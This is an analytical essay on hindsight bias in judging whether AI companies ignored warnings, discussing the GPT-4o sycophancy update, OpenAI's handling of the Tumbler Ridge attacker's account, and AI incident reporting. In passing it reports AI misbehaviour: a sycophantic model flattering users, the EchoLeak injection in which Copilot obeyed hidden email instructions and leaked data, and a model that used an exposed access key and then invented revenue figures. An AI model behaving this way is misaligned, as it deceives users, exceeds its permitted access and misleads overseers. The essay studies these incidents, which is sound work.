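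Hansen and Tickner conclude that needless precautions are rare compared with neglected warnings. To support that, they would have to judge neglected warnings just as strictly. Their count suggests that people who complain about overregulation have exaggerated, but an AI company can't use it to estimate how many of its safety staff's objections would prove unfounded.

### Two opposite mistakes

A reader who believes the original figures will expect too much from enforcing known precautions. In the example of 20 disasters, that reader would expect perfect enforcement to leave five. If the panel is right, it would leave ten, which only research could prevent.

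This matters for AI because it is unclear how many existing safety measures work. Kroll and colleagues say that few if any approaches to managing risk in computing are known to catch problems in a whole system. They also find little research on whether documenting AI models and their data makes anyone safer. A government could require such documents, punish every company that failed to write them, and still prevent little harm. Many AI safety measures don't qualify as known precautions until somebody shows that they work.

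Kroll and colleagues do call for research into which safety practices work, and Barkett and colleagues want more money for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. *Reflections on safety* blames the Challenger accident on both schedule pressure and a poor understanding of the O-rings, so it calls for both a better safety culture and research into provably safe AI designs. But readers who remember only that the hazards were "well-known" are likely to neglect research.

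Looking only at the disasters that happened also makes prevention look cheap, as it did with the ferry's gearbox. Suppose an AI company's safety staff object to 20 releases, one of which would cause serious harm, and delaying a release to fix the problem costs $10 million. If nobody can tell which objection is right, preventing the harm means delaying all 20, which costs $200 million.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss the twentieth objection because the other 19 were unfounded. If the harm cost $1 billion, the company should have delayed all 20 releases, since this would have cost a fifth as much. The Cato Institute's argument comes close to this mistake. If people had wrongly feared doom from every earlier technology, that would be a reason to think a new warning less likely to be true, but it wouldn't show that a cheap precaution was a waste of money.

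Overcorrecting would also mean ignoring the ten disasters that still counted as adoption failures after the panel's review. Some of the precautions proposed for AI cost very little. Barkett and colleagues, for instance, want companies to answer safety objections in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release the product. This would be worthwhile even if a company found very few real problems this way.

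### What is different about AI

Investigators of older disasters had to search files for warnings, but many warnings about AI are already public and dated. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports one from late 2025, in which Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In late 2030, people can compare his warning with the employment figures without relying on anyone's memory.

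However, Amodei said "could" and gave no probability. If the jobs disappear he will look prescient, and if they don't he won't strictly have been wrong. (Amodei accepts that some of the company's predictions will fail. Critics say he exaggerates the dangers to promote the company.)

Forecasts that include numbers are far easier to judge. According to *Reflections on safety*, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. Feynman reported these figures after the Challenger disaster, so hindsight may have affected them. But shuttles then flew another 110 times with one more loss, about what we would expect from the engineers' figure. If the managers had been right, the chance of any loss in those flights would have been about 1 in 900.

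Warnings about AI also vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, and its own survey ranges from biological weapons to people losing their sense of purpose. If each of 1,600 risks independently had a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, at least one would happen in about four years out of five. Somebody would then find the document that described it and ask why nobody had listened. Before blaming anyone, we should ask how likely people had thought that risk was, and whether other risks they had considered equally likely also happened.

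AI companies also talk more openly about the dangers of their own products than NASA or Boeing did. After an AI disaster, it would probably be easy to show that the company knew about the hazard in general terms. That would prove less than the records in Beirut, where officials had written about a specific cargo in a specific building. People would still have to argue over the other three claims, about the remedy, the warning and the cost.

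There may also be no inquiry after an AI catastrophe. *The Stories We Govern By* notes that nuclear regulators could learn from accidents, whereas writers on AI often describe a catastrophe as final, because people who had lost control of an AI system would get no second chance. It adds that most AI failures so far have been small enough to observe and correct. If the worst fears are right, people have to choose precautions before any disaster shows which ones were necessary. They would have more reason to study older disasters, but no chance to correct the lessons they drew from them after an AI catastrophe.

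Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require a disaster. AI companies publish their safety policies and sometimes revise them. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if their standards are slipping. Researchers could start now, but they would have to guard against seeing what they expect. Rival companies release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how close together two events must be to count as linked, and ask people who don't know the company or the date to judge whether each revision made the policy stricter or looser.

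## Judging AI incidents after the fact

People have already accused AI companies and their customers of ignoring warnings before serious harm occurred. To test such an accusation, an investigator needs to know how many similar warnings were not followed by serious harm, but companies and armies rarely publish that number.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it had done well in automated tests and the few users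 who tried it seemed to like it. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists the testers' unease among the reasons to think OpenAI released the update too early. But the testers' warning was vague. Nobody in the hands-on tests explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI writes that, "looking back", the testers were hinting at something important, but a hint is much easier to interpret once you know the outcome.

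OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out fine. According to the newsletter Interconnects, odd-seeming models are common during development, it is hard to work out what is wrong with them, and a company like OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. If OpenAI had 20 testers, and each independently objected to one good model in ten, two or more of them would object to about 61% of good models, so unease among some testers would be a poor reason to cancel a release.

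A complaint from testers could still be a good reason to spend another week on tests. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so even if testers had complained about every one, delaying each by a week would have added five weeks in total. The company expected this update to be fairly subtle, which suggests nobody needed it urgently. But OpenAI could undo a bad update in about a day, which made it less reckless to release one and watch what happened.

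There is a better case that OpenAI neglected a different precaution, a test for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's rules for its models discouraged such behaviour, yet none of its pre-release tests tracked it. OpenAI also trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite research from 2023 on how users may reward agreeable answers instead of correct ones. The fact that users liked the model was not reassuring, because people would probably like a flattering one too.

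None of this reasoning depends on knowing what happened. The new training signal was a reason to test for sycophancy in particular, so it isn't enough for OpenAI to reply that it can't test for every kind of bad behaviour before every update. OpenAI also started adding a sycophancy test within days of withdrawing the update, so adding one can't have been prohibitively difficult. The update looks like an adoption failure because that test was missing, and the testers' unease adds little to the case.

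### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not tell them because the reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reports that OpenAI confirmed the ban and the discussion about telling the police. The police told the Vancouver Sun that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

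The chats described gun violence, and staff debated whether to call the police, according to a TechCrunch article in the AI Incident Database that cites the Wall Street Journal. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson and so not a neutral source, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to report it. It also says OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". That claim is hindsight, because when the reviewers saw the account, more than seven months before the shooting, they knew that somebody had written alarming things about guns.

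*OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. A complaint described in *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026) alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account. If that is true, somebody singled out this account before the shooting, which is much better evidence than an automated flag that the danger was recognizable at the time. The strength of that evidence would still depend on how many similar recommendations OpenAI rejected that summer.

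#### The missing number

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it flags or bans for violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency requests from governments, but no figure for violence. The closest available figure comes from 30 October 2026, when the company said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, or arrests.

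According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. It hasn't promised to include these counts, and the report will cover the second half of 2026, so it won't show what reviewers faced in June 2025.

The decision can't be fairly judged without knowing how many accounts looked as serious, as some invented figures show. Suppose that one attack like this a year comes from an account that reviewers have seen, that telling the police would prevent it one time in ten, and that eight lives are valued at C$64 million. Referring every account that looks as serious is then worth C$6.4 million a year. If each referral takes C$4,000 of police time, the benefit exceeds the cost as long as there are fewer than 1,600 such accounts a year. If we add C$10,000 for the harm to each person reported needlessly, the limit falls to about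 460. On these figures, OpenAI should have referred the account if there were 100 like it a year, but not if there were 10,000.

The harm to people reported needlessly could be much greater than C$10,000. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on chats in which he had allegedly discussed killing his son. The farmer denies guilt. The referral may have saved a child if he is guilty, but otherwise he was detained needlessly.

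O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, no longer requiring a user to discuss a target, a method and a time, and that it would refer the same account today. If so, the 200 referrals should include every account it found that quarter that looked at least as serious. A rough guess is therefore around 800 a year worldwide, which the world's police forces might be able to handle, though it falls between the two limits above. The noise defence looks weaker than one might have expected, but the answer still depends on how much weight one gives to people reported needlessly.

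This estimate is seriously flawed because O'Leary was writing roughly two weeks after the shooting, and whoever decided that the new criteria would cover the account knew what its owner had done. OpenAI could check that decision by giving the file, mixed with others from June 2025, to a panel that doesn't know what any of the account owners did later. The number of users and the quality of the automated system have probably also changed since that June.

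OpenAI's failure to enforce its ban on the attacker may give critics a stronger argument. The attacker opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it missed this one, and the company found the account only after the attacker's name became public. Keeping out people already banned for violence doesn't require predicting which of them are dangerous. But enforcing the ban might not have prevented the shooting, since the attacker could have used a different chatbot or none.

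### The school in Minab

During the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, whose Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

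This case combines three different failures, and only one necessarily involves AI. If the intelligence was out of date, officers working with paper maps might have hit the school too. To show that the officers relied too much on AI, one would need to know how often they rejected the system's suggestions and whether they checked this target less carefully than others. The pace of a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds, makes careless checking plausible, but planners may have chosen many of the targets weeks earlier.

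A claim that warnings were ignored is hard to assess without knowing who warned whom, when, and about what. A message that named the school would be damning. A general complaint that the target list contained old information would be less damning, unless there was an easy way to act on it, such as refusing to strike any building without a recent photograph. An inquiry could find out how many targets lacked one and how long it would have taken to get new photographs.

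The officials also gave their accounts after the strike, and people who approved a target may prefer to blame the software, just as its maker has reason to deny fault. Without the Pentagon's records, outsiders can't tell which of the three failures happened. The number of children killed makes it hard to leave the question open, but it isn't evidence of what the officers knew.

### What AI incident analysis would record

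Researchers have started to propose standard ways to investigate AI incidents. Ezell and colleagues identify three types of cause for incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, and cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

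Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of cause in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private data without the user clicking on anything. The software around the model failed to filter the email (a system factor), the inbox contained a malicious message (a contextual factor), and the model followed its instructions (a cognitive error). From public information, Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They want developers to keep the records needed to answer such questions, including prompts, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and a log of changes to each version.

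These records would help against hindsight bias because nobody can rewrite them after the outcome. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to be able to reconstruct an incident with the same version of the model. Investigators could then run the same situation 100 times, which investigators of train crashes could never do. If the agent leaks the data in 95 runs, a test would probably have caught the fault, but if it leaks the data in only one, the developer has a better excuse for missing it.

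Ezell and colleagues recommend what to store and share, but they don't recommend hiding the outcome from the people who judge. Their storage rules could even make hindsight bias worse. They note that Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default but for up to two years when it detects a violation of its rules, and they recommend something similar. After a few months, an investigator would have the flagged conversations but no ordinary ones to compare them with. They also suggest keeping logs for longer wherever agents do risky work, even if nobody has reported a problem, which would avoid this but reduce privacy somewhat.

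Logs also can't show which concerns seemed urgent at the time. In the Tumbler Ridge case, they could preserve the chats, the flag and the reviewers' names, but not how alarming the account seemed compared with others reviewed that week. The reviewers would have to record that during the review, as a rank or a probability. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says staff assess the risk in escalated cases using "structured criteria". If the company keeps the results, it could count how many other accounts seemed as risky.

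#### Near misses and false alarms

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares existing rules and databases and finds that they define "incident" differently. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only when actual harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database also accepts near harms, and a Californian law covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt. Other dangerous industries routinely monitor near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for AI.

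The paper also raises concerns about alert fatigue, since more sensitive monitoring gives staff more alarms to check. Automatic monitoring isn't enough by itself. In one cited study of cloud services for generative AI, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper's main text doesn't discuss hindsight bias, though better records of near misses would help counter this bias.

Near misses are needed, but most of the missing cases are false alarms, such as a tester who dislikes a good model or a teenager who writes violent fiction. Incident databases wouldn't normally include these because they aren't incidents, so the companies would have to count them.

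OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In September 2026 it announced regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models (KSL, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*). The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reports in *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (2026) that any employee can propose a case, and that it need not have caused harm or be part of a pattern. In one of the first six cases, a model looking for a Californian county's revenue figures used an access key that it found exposed in public code, still couldn't get the data, and made the figures up.

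OpenAI's reports on its models' misbehaviour could become good evidence of what the company knew and when. But OpenAI prioritises new kinds of behaviour and cases that challenge its safeguards, and it warns against using the reports to estimate how often its models misbehave. If a reported behaviour later causes a disaster, journalists will quickly find the report, but they will still not know how many equally worrying behaviours caused no disaster.

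Insurers want better data because they have to set prices. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, and they compare the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. That comparison helps show whether AI is becoming more dangerous or just more common, but not how many warnings were false, because it leaves out warnings that no incident followed.

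### Asking a language model what went wrong

Investigators may soon leave part of this work to AI. In a 2024 demonstration mentioned by Sidhu and colleagues, Mylius used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports. Several public databases get their reports from news articles, which usually give the outcome in the first sentence. The models have also learned from many human accounts of disasters, often written by people who thought the disaster was easy to foresee.

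No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how much telling a language model the outcome of an AI incident changes its verdict. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a model the same case file with the real ending, a false ending or none, as Fischhoff did with the Gurkha war, and ask how likely the harm had been. Each run would start without any record of earlier answers, whereas Baron and Hershey's students remembered theirs. The researchers would need many different files, though, because even a thousand answers about one file would be weak evidence about another.

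They would also have to use invented incidents, or ones that happened after the model's training data ended. A model asked to judge the GPT-4o update may well have been trained on OpenAI's apology. Telling it to ignore the apology would be like telling jurors to ignore the flood in Duluth, and there is no particular reason to expect it to work better.

Investigators can completely withhold an incident's outcome from a model that has never been exposed to the incident, which is hard to do with human experts once a case is famous. Several such models could serve as an inexpensive version of a blinded panel. Their judgments would also have to be accurate, because a model that puts every risk at 50% regardless of the outcome has no hindsight bias but is useless.

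A model used to suggest causes will probably find some whenever it is asked, so its output needs a further check. Before trusting its finding that OpenAI ignored a warning about GPT-4o, an investigator could give it the internal files on ten updates that caused no trouble, tell it that each had gone badly wrong, and count the ignored warnings it finds.
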